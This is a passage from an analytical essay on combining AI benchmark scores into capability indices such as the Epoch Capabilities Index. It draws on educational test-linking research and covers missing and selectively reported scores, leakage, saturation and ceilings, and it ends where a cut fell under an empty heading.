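*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method as "difficulty-based task weighting", but difficulty affects the information only through p. Difficulty determines which models a benchmark can measure well, so a very hard test provides little information about a model that scores near zero. The normal approximation is also poor near 0% and 100%, so the formula is most useful for scores in the middle of the range.

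Noise has an equally strong effect, since halving it quadruples a benchmark's influence. But the fit treats any departure from the curve as noise, including real differences in skill. If some models are unusually good at vision for their general level, a vision benchmark will look noisy and get less weight. Epoch AI says the index gives more weight to benchmarks that "carry the most signal", but this means signal about the ability the benchmarks share. That suits a measure of general capability, but an important skill that develops separately from the others will have little influence on the index.

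### Splitting and double counting

Splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight in the least-squares fit by Ho and colleagues. The newer Bayesian method estimates noise separately for each benchmark, which reduces this effect only slightly. For example, if a test has 198 questions and 10 points of noise, the limited number of questions alone would produce only about 3.6 points at a score of 50%. The rest comes from differences in test setup and from models being better or worse at this kind of task than their general level suggests. If that part is the same in both halves, each half has about 10.6 points of noise. The fit treats the two errors as independent, so together the halves get about 1.8 times the weight of the original test.

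Including several benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing can give one ability extra influence on an index, which the OECD handbook calls double counting. Ho and colleagues' data included the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, as well as LiveBench, whose average includes a mathematics category. These tests differ in difficulty, so they are useful for linking old models to new ones. But where several of them can measure the same model, mathematics counts more than once.

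A high correlation between two indicators isn't enough to show that they measure the same thing. In an index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but the handbook leaves open whether they measured different things. Ho and colleagues note that users of their method can select benchmarks or give some more weight. This could correct for double counting, but someone would again have to choose the weights.

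## What educational testing requires before different tests share a scale

An index that covers several years has to treat scores on different tests as measurements of the same thing, whatever weights it uses. Exam boards have worked on this problem for about a century, because they write new questions every year but want a given score to keep its meaning. They routinely link tests, but under conditions that most AI benchmarks don't meet.

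### Collecting the data

The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) describes three standard designs for linking tests. In the most direct, one group of students takes both tests. The correlation between their two scores gives some evidence of whether the tests measure the same thing. But students may be tired when they take the second test, or may have picked up hints for it from the first.

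Testers can compare the difficulty of two tests by splitting a large group at random and giving each half one test. Any difference between the average scores then comes from the tests or from chance. If the halves take their tests at different times, it is harder to be sure the two groups are still equivalent.

When the groups taking two tests are known to differ in ability, the tests need some questions in common. One group takes test A, the other takes test B, and both answer the shared questions. If the second group does better on the shared questions, testers can allow for that advantage when they compare A with B. The shared questions have to cover the same content as both tests. Because nobody takes all of A and B, testers can't calculate the correlation between them directly.

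### Converting the scores

Suppose one group takes two tests. On test X the average is 60 and the standard deviation is 10, while on test Y they are 45 and 15. The linear conversion is:

score on Y = 45 + (15/10) × (score on X − 60)

A score of 70 on X becomes 60 on Y. Both are one standard deviation above average, so the conversion simply matches z-scores.

A linear conversion also assumes that a point on X is worth 1.5 points on Y everywhere on the scale. A score of 100 on X would become 105 on Y, which is impossible if Y has a maximum of 100. An equipercentile conversion avoids this by matching ranks. If 90% of the group scores below 75 on X and 90% scores below 62 on Y, then 75 on X counts as 62 on Y. Repeating this at every percentile produces a curve, which can bend where one test is too easy. Drawing the curve accurately requires many test-takers, especially at the ends, where few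 score.

The arithmetic for converting scores works for any pair of tests. It could even turn reading scores into mathematics scores, but nobody could interpret the results.

### Four grades of linking

Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, warned against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable. His report and a 1993 article by Robert Linn sorted links into grades according to how similar the tests are. The National Research Council used four:

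| Grade | What the tests have in common | What the link allows |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Content, difficulty, reliability, testing conditions and purpose | Using either score in place of the other |
| Calibration | A general framework, but not length, difficulty or reliability | Reporting both on one scale, with different margins of error |
| Projection | Possibly nothing except a group that took both | Predicting one score from the other |
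| Moderation | Neither the content nor equivalent groups of test-takers | Very general comparisons |

Different forms of the SAT, an American college admissions test, meet the conditions for equating. Linking a short screening test to its full-length version is a typical case of calibration.

Projection can look like a conversion but behaves differently. If tests X and Y in the example have a correlation of 0.8, the best prediction for a student with 70 on X is 57 on Y:

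45 + 0.8 × (15/10) × (70 − 60) = 57

The prediction is closer to the average than the converted score of 60, because a high score on X partly reflects luck and skills that Y doesn't test. Predicting X from Y gives a student with 57 on Y a score of about 66 on X, not 70, so two tests linked by prediction don't share a scale.

Even two tests of the same subject can fall short of the requirements for equating. When Virginia switched commercial tests in 1997, 596 eighth-graders took both mathematics tests. Their scores correlated at 0.81, which leaves about a third of the variation in one score unexplained by the other. The state still found the link useful in mathematics, reading and language, but judged the tests in some other subjects too different to link.

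Equating also has to satisfy a condition associated with the psychometrician Frederic Lord, that it shouldn't matter to a candidate which test they take. Two tests with the same average difficulty can fail this condition if one is less reliable. Suppose a candidate's true level is 50 and the pass mark is 60. The candidate has about a 2% chance of passing a test with a standard error of 5 points, but about a 16% chance if the standard error is 10 points. Candidates below the pass mark are therefore better off taking the less reliable test, and those above it are better off taking the more reliable one.

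### "Uncommon Measures"

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents thought the country could get comparable results by linking the tests that states and publishers already had. Congress asked the National Research Council whether such linking was feasible, and whether students' results could be reported on the scale of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey that tests samples of American students.

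*Uncommon Measures* (1999), a National Research Council report, concluded that it wasn't feasible to link the full range of existing US achievement tests to each other on a single scale, or to the National Assessment of Educational Progress. It also found that linking smaller sets of tests helped little unless the tests were already very similar. Similar subject matter wasn't enough, because the tests' format, margin of error, use, and consequences for students and schools also mattered.

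The committee drew on several earlier attempts to link tests. The largest was the Anchor Test Study, which Congress requested in the early 1970s. It linked eight reading tests that made up almost 90% of those used in the states. About 200,000 students took part in one phase, and 21 groups of roughly 5,000 took pairs of tests in another. The links were reasonably accurate overall, but the relationships between the tests differed among racial groups. The conversion tables were also obsolete by the time the results came out, because the tests had changed so much.

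Later attempts to link state tests to NAEP had larger errors. Linn and Kiplinger's *Linking Statewide Tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress* used 1990 results from four states to make equipercentile conversions, then applied them to 1992 results. The conversions estimated state averages adequately, but they were off by about 0.3 standard deviations near the bottom of the scale. In a 1998 study of four other links, the 95% confidence interval for an individual student's converted score was almost two standard deviations wide.

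Links between group averages often worked better. North Carolina's test predicted statewide NAEP results with only modest error, even though the link needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. The committee's conclusion is therefore strongest for individual scores, such as those an AI index uses to rank models. A trend line through many models is more like a state average, because errors specific to one model partly cancel out. But an error in the link between old and new tests does not cancel out, because it shifts the scores of every model on one side of the link.

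The National Academy of Education's *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020) says that the central challenges Mislevy described in 1992 remain.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP had already had trouble linking two versions of its own test. Its 1986 results showed steep falls in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds compared with 1984. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that officials didn't believe the results. Scores for 13-year-olds and for other subjects looked normal, and neither state officials nor commercial test publishers had seen a similar decline. NAEP delayed its report while it looked for a cause. One early suggestion was that some students had been upset by the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day when students were taking the test.

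Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected that changes in how NAEP gave the test had contributed to the anomaly, but they could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a separate government panel reached a similar conclusion. Students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak students also widened, which suggested that the changes had hurt weaker students most. The panel thought the 1984 scores might also have been unusually high. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, thought instead that the decline was real and that changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics, had contributed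 to it.

In 1988, NAEP gave students both the 1984 and 1986 versions of its reading assessment, a procedure called a bridge study. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, wrote that the large falls in the 1986 results probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Context includes a question's position in the booklet and the material around it.

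According to the National Research Council, researchers found several very small effects, none of which could have caused the problem alone. They still didn't fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP left them out of its trend report. Zwick and colleagues ended with the advice, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

NAEP has mostly followed it since. Mazzeo and von Davier, in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, explain that NAEP assumes any change could matter unless evidence shows otherwise. It repeats whole blocks of questions from one assessment to the next and runs a bridge study when a design change could affect the blocks' context. Its eighth-grade reading tests of 2005 and 2007 shared ten of their 13 blocks. The Intelligence Index, by contrast, replaced or revised all its tests within a year.

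NAEP also kept an older test alongside its main one to track long-term trends. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, which oversees NAEP, even the trends from these two tests do not quite match over the years both cover.

### Where AI benchmarks fit

Different AI benchmarks rarely share questions, so they have to be linked through models tested on more than one benchmark. The models tested on both MMLU and GPQA Diamond, for example, are like a group of students who took two tests. The ECI combines many such groups, with a different set of models for each pair of benchmarks.

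The design is sound, but the benchmarks' content is a problem. Scores on LAMBADA's word-prediction task and FrontierMath's mathematics problems would not be interchangeable, even after a conversion. Tests from successive years of the same competition, such as AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, come much closer to meeting the conditions for equating.

The ECI is therefore at best a calibration, and only if its benchmarks largely measure a common ability. Item response theory has the same limitation when schools use it. The National Research Council says the method applies only when all the questions assess the same material, and that it needs results from a large, representative group.

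The high correlations between AI benchmarks are evidence for a common ability, but that evidence may be weaker for some types of test. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated models' abilities on each benchmark separately. The estimates agreed strongly across most of the benchmarks it used to study pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. They agreed less across four benchmarks it used to study extra computation at answering time, although each was still informative about the others.

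When a benchmark also requires a separate skill, such as vision, the link is more like a projection. It may predict scores well for models similar to those used to fit it and badly for others. Educational researchers check for this by calculating the link separately for different groups of students. Researchers building an AI index could do the same by grouping models by developer. If leaving out Claude models greatly changed the estimated difficulty of coding benchmarks relative to mathematics benchmarks, the link would depend on which models were included. Some dependence seems likely, given the ECI formula's systematic errors for Gemini and Claude models on GeoBench.

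Results on individual questions would allow better checks. Ho and colleagues think adapting their method to such data is promising, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should have to publish it. With this data, testers could also reuse some questions from an old benchmark in a new one to link the two, as exam boards do.

Lord's condition fails too, because developers can choose which results to announce. California once considered letting school districts pick from a list of linked tests, with financial rewards for schools that scored well. Many people feared that districts would pick whichever test best matched their curriculum, and experts doubted that the links would be good enough. The state chose a single test for everyone instead.

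### What is easier and harder with AI models

Unlike students, AI models don't get tired, and if each question starts a new session, earlier questions can't affect later answers. A tester can give the same unchanged model two benchmarks on the same day, or repeat one a year later. This removes the main drawbacks of having one group take both tests and makes bridge studies much easier. METR had the material for a bridge study when it re-estimated 14 models on its larger set of tasks. Models with downloadable weights are especially useful because their developers can't withdraw the copies testers already have.

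Testing conditions still matter. A new prompt, scaffold or grader can change scores, just as a new test booklet can, and the effect may differ between models, as it did when Artificial Analysis updated its graders in August. Mazzeo and von Davier describe a similar problem in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The effect of a booklet's design varied by country, so a single international correction could remove only part of it.

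A bigger difficulty is that each new model is trained differently. Kentucky and North Carolina had a similar problem when scores rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on NAEP. As teaching matched the state tests more closely, those tests became easier for each new group of students, and the old links to NAEP went out of date. AI developers can train models for a well-known benchmark much more directly, and its questions may also leak into the training data.

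The earlier three-model example shows how this can distort a trend. The middle model scored 88% on the easy test, which put it 2 logits above the old model. If leaked questions had raised that score from 73%, the true gap would be only 1 logit. The 12% score on the hard test would still place that test 2 logits above the middle model, so the new model would be 3 logits above the old one instead of 4, and the leak would have overstated progress by a third.

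A leak on the hard test would instead make the new model look less advanced. But older questions have usually had longer to spread online, so overstated progress seems the more likely error.

There are also far fewer AI models than students, and many are related versions from the same developers. If one developer's models are unusually good at a particular benchmark, ten of them provide much less evidence about that benchmark's difficulty than ten unrelated models would.

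### How error grows along a chain

A trend over many years needs several links in a row, and each one adds some error. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

total error = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

Four links with a standard error of 1 point each give a total standard error of √4 = 2 points, and nine give 3. The total grows more slowly than the number of links because some errors cancel. However, one poor link can account for most of the total. If one of the four has an error of 3 points, the total is √12, or about 3.5 points, and improving the other three would make little difference.

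Linking two models by more than one route reduces the error. If two independent four-link chains each have an error of 2 points, their average has an error of about 1.4. The ECI uses every available route at once, which is an advantage over linking each version of an index only to the one before. The benefit is smaller when the routes share a benchmark or the same few models, because some of their errors are then the same.

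Errors in the same direction add up. If leaks made each of the four links overstate progress by 1 point, the chain would overstate it by 4. Testing more models would not fix this, because the bias affects all of them. The standard error calculated from the scores could still be only 2 points, since it does not include this bias.

Exam boards routinely write new forms of a test, which suggests a way to look for such a bias. A tester could write new questions to the same specification as an old benchmark, keep them private, and give both sets to models from several generations. If the two sets were equally hard for models that predate the leak but recent models did better on the old questions, the difference would show roughly how much leaks and practice had inflated the recent models' scores.

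## Missing scores and scores from different sources

A link between old and new tests depends on which models have scores on both, and on who measured those scores. Public data cover only a small share of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Ho and colleagues had scores for 19% of the pairs in their dataset, and the four-axis index has only 6%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 4,493 public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, or 7.6% of the possible pairs.

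A compiler can raise the fill rate by discarding scores, so the fill rate alone is a poor measure of data quality. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged near-duplicates, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. That left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Requiring at least 20 scores per model and 12 per benchmark would have raised the fill rate to 47.8% but kept less than a third of the original scores.

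### Why the gaps are not random

Scores missing at random would make an index less precise without biasing it. Most missing scores follow a pattern, however, because testers rarely run new models on old tests or old models on new ones. Epoch AI also prioritizes frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is less complete, as a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

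Such gaps depend mainly on a model's age and general ability, which its other scores help to estimate. Not testing a 2026 model on GSM8K therefore loses little information about the model, but it leaves fewer models to connect the old tests to the new ones.

A developer that leaves out disappointing results does more damage, because whether a score is missing then depends on the score itself. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, on which its model's results vary around its general level with a standard deviation of 5 points, and publishes the best five. On average, the published results will be about 3.7 points too high. At scores near 50%, this would raise the model's estimated capability by 0.7 ECI points on benchmarks as steep as ARC-AGI, and by nearly 2 on benchmarks as shallow as WeirdML. An outsider who sees only the five published scores can't detect the error.

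### Ways to handle the gaps

**Dropping models with missing scores** can leave very few models when an index covers many benchmarks. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix, 42 models had scores on the same four benchmarks, but only six had scores on the same 13. The method also works only if the remaining models are typical of those dropped.

**Averaging the available scores** assumes that a model would have scored about as well on the tests it didn't take. This assumption fails when newer models take harder tests, as in the earlier example where three very different models all averaged 50%.

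**Nearest-neighbor filling** replaces a model's missing score on a test with the average score of models that had similar results on shared tests. It works only if at least one similar model has a score on the missing test. The closest matches for a 2026 model are mostly other 2026 models, which usually haven't been run on the old tests either.

**Low-rank matrix completion** assumes that a few hidden numbers per model account for most of its scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's version, BenchPress, converts percentages to logits, standardizes each benchmark, and predicts:

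standardized score = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The two a's belong to the model and the two b's to the benchmark. A computer chooses the values that best match the known scores, with a penalty on large values, and uses them to fill the empty cells. Using two hidden numbers for each model and benchmark gave the smallest errors. The model offset is the average of a model's standardized scores, so it has the same weakness as any average of available scores, and the last two terms have to correct for that.

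**Rank aggregation** combines the models' rankings on each test and ignores the size of their scores. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, consider every complete ranking that fits the known results on a test. If A beats B and C wasn't tested, the possible orders are C-A-B, A-C-B and A-B-C. C beats A in one of the three and beats B in two, so C gets a third of a win over A and two-thirds of a win over B. The final ranking comes from adding up each model's wins across all tests, which is called a Borda count. This method puts the three models from the earlier example in the right order.

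But the method treats a model that skipped a test as equally likely to have finished in any position. Suppose there are five models, each better than the one before. The first three take an old test and the last three take a new one. The method gives them 2.5, 4, 4, 4 and 5.5 wins. The middle three tie, although the third model beat the second on the old test and the fourth beat the third on the new one. A long series of AI models has the same structure, with many more steps.

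Himmi and colleagues tested the method by removing 5% to 40% of the scores at random from collections that included GLUE and SuperGLUE. Its rankings stayed more stable than those from averaging, often by more than 0.1 in rank correlation. They compared each method's rankings with the ranking it produced from the full data, so the test measures stability, not correctness. AI indices lack 80% or more of their scores, a larger share than the test removed, and those scores are not missing at random.

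**A latent scale** doesn't require filling in missing scores, because it is fitted only to the scores that exist. It handles the five-model chain correctly. It assumes that the formula is right and that, once a model's capability is accounted for, whether a score is missing is unrelated to what that score would have been. Selective reporting violates the second assumption.

### Experiments that hide known scores

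Researchers test these methods by hiding scores they already have and predicting them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, and BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. Regressions on related benchmarks were about as accurate, but gave no prediction for roughly 15% of the hidden scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave GPT-5.5 the results of five similar models and asked it to predict the missing score. Its median error was 4.7 points with the model and benchmark names hidden and 3.5 with them shown, possibly because some of the leaderboards were in its training data.

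In a more realistic test, they predicted results for 27 models using only data from earlier models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. The real improvement is smaller, because these figures count each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 30 scores and ten are known, a third of its errors are automatically zero.

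In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) avoided missing scores by running 65 models on all 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, using the same software. They then treated some models as new, gave each one 16 carefully chosen questions, and predicted its scores on 112 other tasks. The mean error was under 7 points, and it fell below 6 with 128 questions. A statistical model with several abilities predicted scores more accurately than one with a single ability.

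Some of that error is unavoidable. Krumdick and colleagues checked each prediction against a model's results on 128 questions, and a score from a sample that size is off by about 3 points on average. Their main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now account for most frontier models.

These errors are somewhat smaller than the 10 points that Ho and colleagues found by cross-validation, but the studies average errors differently. If the errors were normally distributed, the 10-point figure would correspond to a median error of about 7 points and a mean error of about 8.

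For comparison, a random sample of about 55 questions gives a median error of 4.6 points when a model's true score is near 50%. If the model is still available, running a small part of the missing test is therefore as good as predicting the score from all the other results. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats these as separate tasks, since a completely missing score has to be inferred from other tests and other models. Running 55 multiple-choice questions is cheap, but running 55 long agentic tasks could still cost a lot.

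All the experiments on public data are limited because the scores hidden for testing aren't much like the missing ones. Somebody thought each hidden score worth obtaining and publishing. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) ran the same kind of test on four score matrices and could also check predictions only where a score existed.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the fifth of predictions they rated most trustworthy had a median error of only 1.8 points. Predictions were most reliable when the data included many scores for both the model and the benchmark, closely related models and benchmarks, and recent models. Few of these conditions hold when predicting a 2023 model's score on a 2026 benchmark.

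A small error in percentage points can also hide a large error in capability. If a test is far too hard for an old model, a prediction of 1% will be within a point of the true score whether the test's difficulty is 4 or 8 logits above the model's capability. The experiments are therefore good evidence that missing scores can be filled in for models and tests from the same period, but much weaker evidence that benchmarks can be linked across several years.

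### Which scores enter the ECI

The ECI requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing. For a domain-specific index, Epoch AI requires two scores and widens the range to between 5% and 95%. Requiring a minimum number of scores seems to help. When Ho and colleagues allowed models with fewer scores, most estimates stayed about the same, but more models came out implausibly strong or weak.

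The rule affects which models appear. A new frontier model needs four tests that it hasn't saturated, and a small model needs four on which it scores above 10%. The rule also introduces a slight bias near the limits. If a weak model's true level on a test is 9%, that test counts toward the four only when the model happens to score above 10%. Weak models that barely qualify will therefore tend to look slightly better than they are, and strong models that barely qualify will tend to look slightly worse.

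Leaving out models released before 2023 matters more. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 earlier scores, the slope of the trend through record-setting models fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year on their scale. With so few early scores, it is hard to tell whether progress was slower before 2023 or the early estimates are poor.

When a model has results at several settings, the ECI uses the highest score on each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that this is meant to capture the upper end of a model's capabilities. The ECI combines results across levels of thinking effort and hosting companies, but only for versions with the same name and release date.

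Taking a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings is reasonable for measuring what the model can do at its best, but the result may not describe any version a customer can use, because the best mathematics score may come from one setting and the best coding score from another. Taking the maximum also favors lucky runs. If four settings are equally good and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average.

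Older models often had only one setting, while current ones have several, so this rule probably makes progress look slightly faster than it was. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids the problem by treating each level of thinking effort as a separate test-taker, but this spreads a model's scores over several rows of an already sparse matrix.

### Who measured the scores

The ECI's list of benchmarks has grown to 59, which Epoch AI divides by source:

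| Source | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified |
| External leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam, Remote Labor Index |
| Developers' reports | 14 | GSM8K, MMLU, WinoGrande |

Epoch AI uses a consistent setup for its own tests and repeats most of them. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5, which removes most of the random variation between runs. The people who run external leaderboards, many of whom created the benchmark, have less reason to inflate a particular model's score, but they don't necessarily test every model in the same way.

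Developers decide how to test their models and which results to publish, and they also publish scores for competitors' models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that roughly four in five of their scores come from developers' materials and about half come from outside the model's own developer. These figures are consistent if around 30% come from rivals' announcements, which usually include a few competing models for comparison. A developer has a strong incentive to find the best prompt for its own model, and much less incentive to do so for a competitor's.

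### How far apart the scores can be

In early 2025, OpenAI announced that o3-mini had solved 32% of FrontierMath's problems at high reasoning effort with a Python tool, but Epoch AI measured 11%. YafahEdelman, a researcher at Epoch AI, pointed out the gap in *FrontierMath Score of o3-mini Much Lower Than Claimed*. In the discussion of the post, YafahEdelman thought an innocent explanation was plausible but still considered OpenAI's labeling misleading, because "o3-mini (high)" was the name of a specific ChatGPT option.

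That case is extreme. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work in which repeated runs with identical prompts differed by 1 to 3 points, and different testing software moved scores by more than 5. Near the middle of the range, 5 points is worth about 1 ECI point on ARC-AGI and 2.5 on WeirdML. Four choices can produce gaps of this size or larger:

- **Prompts.** Testers may include worked examples or ask for the answer in a particular format. Epoch AI attributes differences between its own results and published ones to the test settings, but often can't identify the exact cause because the other testers didn't report their prompt or temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words).
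- **Tools.** A model that can run code or search the web is taking a different test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools as two separate benchmarks.
- **Attempts.** If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem and gets four independent tries, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to fail the same problems repeatedly. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI gives models credit only for the first attempt.
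- **Thinking budget.** The effort setting alone can move a score a long way, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index.

Developers can honestly report scores from several attempts or with tools, as long as they disclose it. But an index can mislead readers if it puts a score from four attempts with tools next to another developer's score from one attempt without them.

### Dilution, and a possible correction

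Epoch AI accepts that developers may publish only their best results. But it also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, and it argues that these sources reduce the effect of cherry-picking because they report results regardless of the outcome.

The argument is convincing for current models, which have many independent scores, but less so for early ones. Epoch AI added a set of older benchmarks from developers' reports to widen the range of difficulty. That set includes 13 of the 15 pre-2023 benchmarks on its list. The exceptions are MATH Level 5, which Epoch AI runs itself, and the first version of ARC-AGI. The four-score rule doesn't restrict sources, so a model from 2023 could qualify on its developer's figures alone.

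YafahEdelman similarly objected in a comment that the early part of a trend based on the Intelligence Index comes from "a source we know nothing about," because some of the index's scores for older models were estimates of unclear origin. Developers' reports are better, since they at least name the test and usually describe some of the settings. But the early part of the ECI has a milder version of the same problem, and more data on new models won't fix it.

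Inflated scores could bias the measured trend in either direction. If the oldest models' scores are inflated and the newest models' are not, measured progress will be slower than actual progress. It could be faster if the inflated scores belong to the models in between, as in the earlier example of leaked questions. Ho and colleagues compared capabilities estimated from benchmarks that developers report with those estimated from benchmarks they don't, and found a small difference that was not statistically significant.

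If every score on a benchmark is inflated equally, the ECI doesn't change. For example, if all developers' MMLU scores are 0.2 logits too high, the estimated difficulty of MMLU will be slightly too low, but the models' estimated capabilities will stay the same. Uneven inflation does distort the ECI, such as when one developer allows more attempts than another or leaves out its bad results.

A statistical correction would add a term for the source:

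logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty) + source effect

The source effect would be zero for independent runs. For developers' reports, the fit would estimate it from models that have both kinds of score on the same test. If developers reported 60% where independent testers found 55%, the effect would be about 0.2 logits, and the fit would subtract that amount from developers' other scores. A separate effect for each developer would handle uneven inflation better, but it would need far more pairs of scores and would be hard to distinguish from real differences, such as one developer's models being unusually good at coding.

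Apparently nobody has yet fitted such a term for a capability index. Epoch AI's index and the four-axis index allow for errors only through a noise level for each benchmark, which can't correct errors that mostly go in one direction.

The pairs of scores needed to estimate a source effect exist, but compilers tend to discard them. When sources disagree, Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one value for each model and benchmark, preferring the developer's release announcement to a leaderboard. They record the source of each score they keep and, where known, the settings behind it. If they also kept the rejected values, they could estimate a source effect, but the estimate could correct only scores that developers chose to publish, because a withheld result has no pair.

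## How saturated benchmarks affect a long trend line

Even complete and honestly reported scores can distort a trend line's shape. Benchmark scores follow S-curves, so the same gain in capability adds many percentage points in the middle of a test's range and almost none near the top.

### Fixed tests and replaced tests

Suppose an index is the plain average of three tests with difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, all with a slope of 1. Developers release five models in turn, each exactly 2 logits more capable than the last:

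| Capability | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 21% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 79% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.8% | 98% | 99% |

The average rises by 29 points, then 29, 17 and 4. Progress was steady, but a chart of the index would show it almost stopping.

Replacing saturated tests distorts the trend in another way. If the compiler swaps the easy test for one with a difficulty of 6 when the third model comes out, that model's average drops from 79% to 50%. The fourth model scores 79% on the new set, and another swap takes it back to 50%. Someone who plotted only the scores after each revision would see no progress. The top score on the Intelligence Index fell between August and October 2026 for much the same reason.

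Linking is meant to remove both effects. The fourth model's 88% on the hard test gives it an ability of 6, which is 2 logits above that test's difficulty, whichever other tests the index includes. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof" because it allows comparisons even after individual benchmarks saturate. But linking uses the same scores, and those near the top or bottom of a test's range contain little information about ability.

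### How precise a nearly perfect score is

Going from 95% to 97% is a gain of 0.53 logits, more than the 0.41 logits between 50% and 60%. On a 198-question test, the first gain takes four more correct answers and the second takes about 20. Taken alone, those four answers would add 6.6 ECI points on a test with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's. That is almost half a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace, which Epoch AI measures at 14 points a year. In the full fit, the model's other scores would offset much of this effect.

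An early version of Epoch AI's ECI data has many examples of quite different models getting similar scores on a benchmark. GPT-5 mini at high effort and GPT-5 at medium effort both scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, but their ECIs were 144 and 150. Llama 3-8B and the original GPT-4 both scored 1% on the same test, with ECIs of 116 and 126.

A score of 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, determines a model's capability to within about 0.75 ECI points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4 points.

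That calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level. Epoch AI's Bayesian method assumes that noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, which would reduce the error at 95% to about 1.7 points. Real scores tend to scatter less there, so the 4-point estimate is probably too high. Neither figure allows for faulty questions. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, a score of 95% would imply a capability about 4.5 points higher than the standard curve gives, compared with only 0.3 points higher for a score of 50%.

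Ho and colleagues are concerned that a benchmark's difficulty can be overestimated, which mostly affects the newest part of a trend line. The first model to do well on a very hard new benchmark may get too high a capability estimate, especially if it has saturated the older ones. Later results should correct the estimate, but readers usually care most about the newest part of the line.

### Ceilings below 100%

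If 7% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 93%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors can limit scores in this way, but their curve still rises to 100%. Here is what that curve would infer on a test with a slope of 1:

| True distance above the test's difficulty | Score | Distance inferred by the standard curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.5% | −0.1 |
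| 2 | 81.9% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 91.3% | 2.4 |
| 6 | 92.8% | 2.6 |

Each model is 2 logits better than the one before, but the gains on the curve shrink from 1.65 logits for the first to 0.2 for the last, so the curve again shows the slowdown that linking was supposed to remove. Harder tests would correct most of this error for models tested on them.

The table holds the test's difficulty and slope fixed. In a real fit, a low ceiling can also lead to overestimating the difficulty or underestimating the slope, which affects the estimates for every model that took the test.

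A ceiling of 93% is realistic for some kinds of benchmark. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong answer keys using 114 models' responses to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Their method flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions suitable for the analysis. About 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the rest, so roughly 6% to 7% of all the keys were wrong or debatable. This is only a rough guide to the ceilings of capability tests, because many of the questions asked which of two or more responses was better. GPT-5.4 also made the final judgment on most of the keys, and a strong model may still give the answer in a debatable key.

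Knowing a benchmark's ceiling would also help catch suspicious scores. One model that judges other models' answers agreed with 78% of the wrong answer keys that Land and Bikel detected, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suspect contamination or training aimed at the benchmark. On the standard curve, those extra matches would count as evidence of greater capability.

### Correcting for guessing and ceilings

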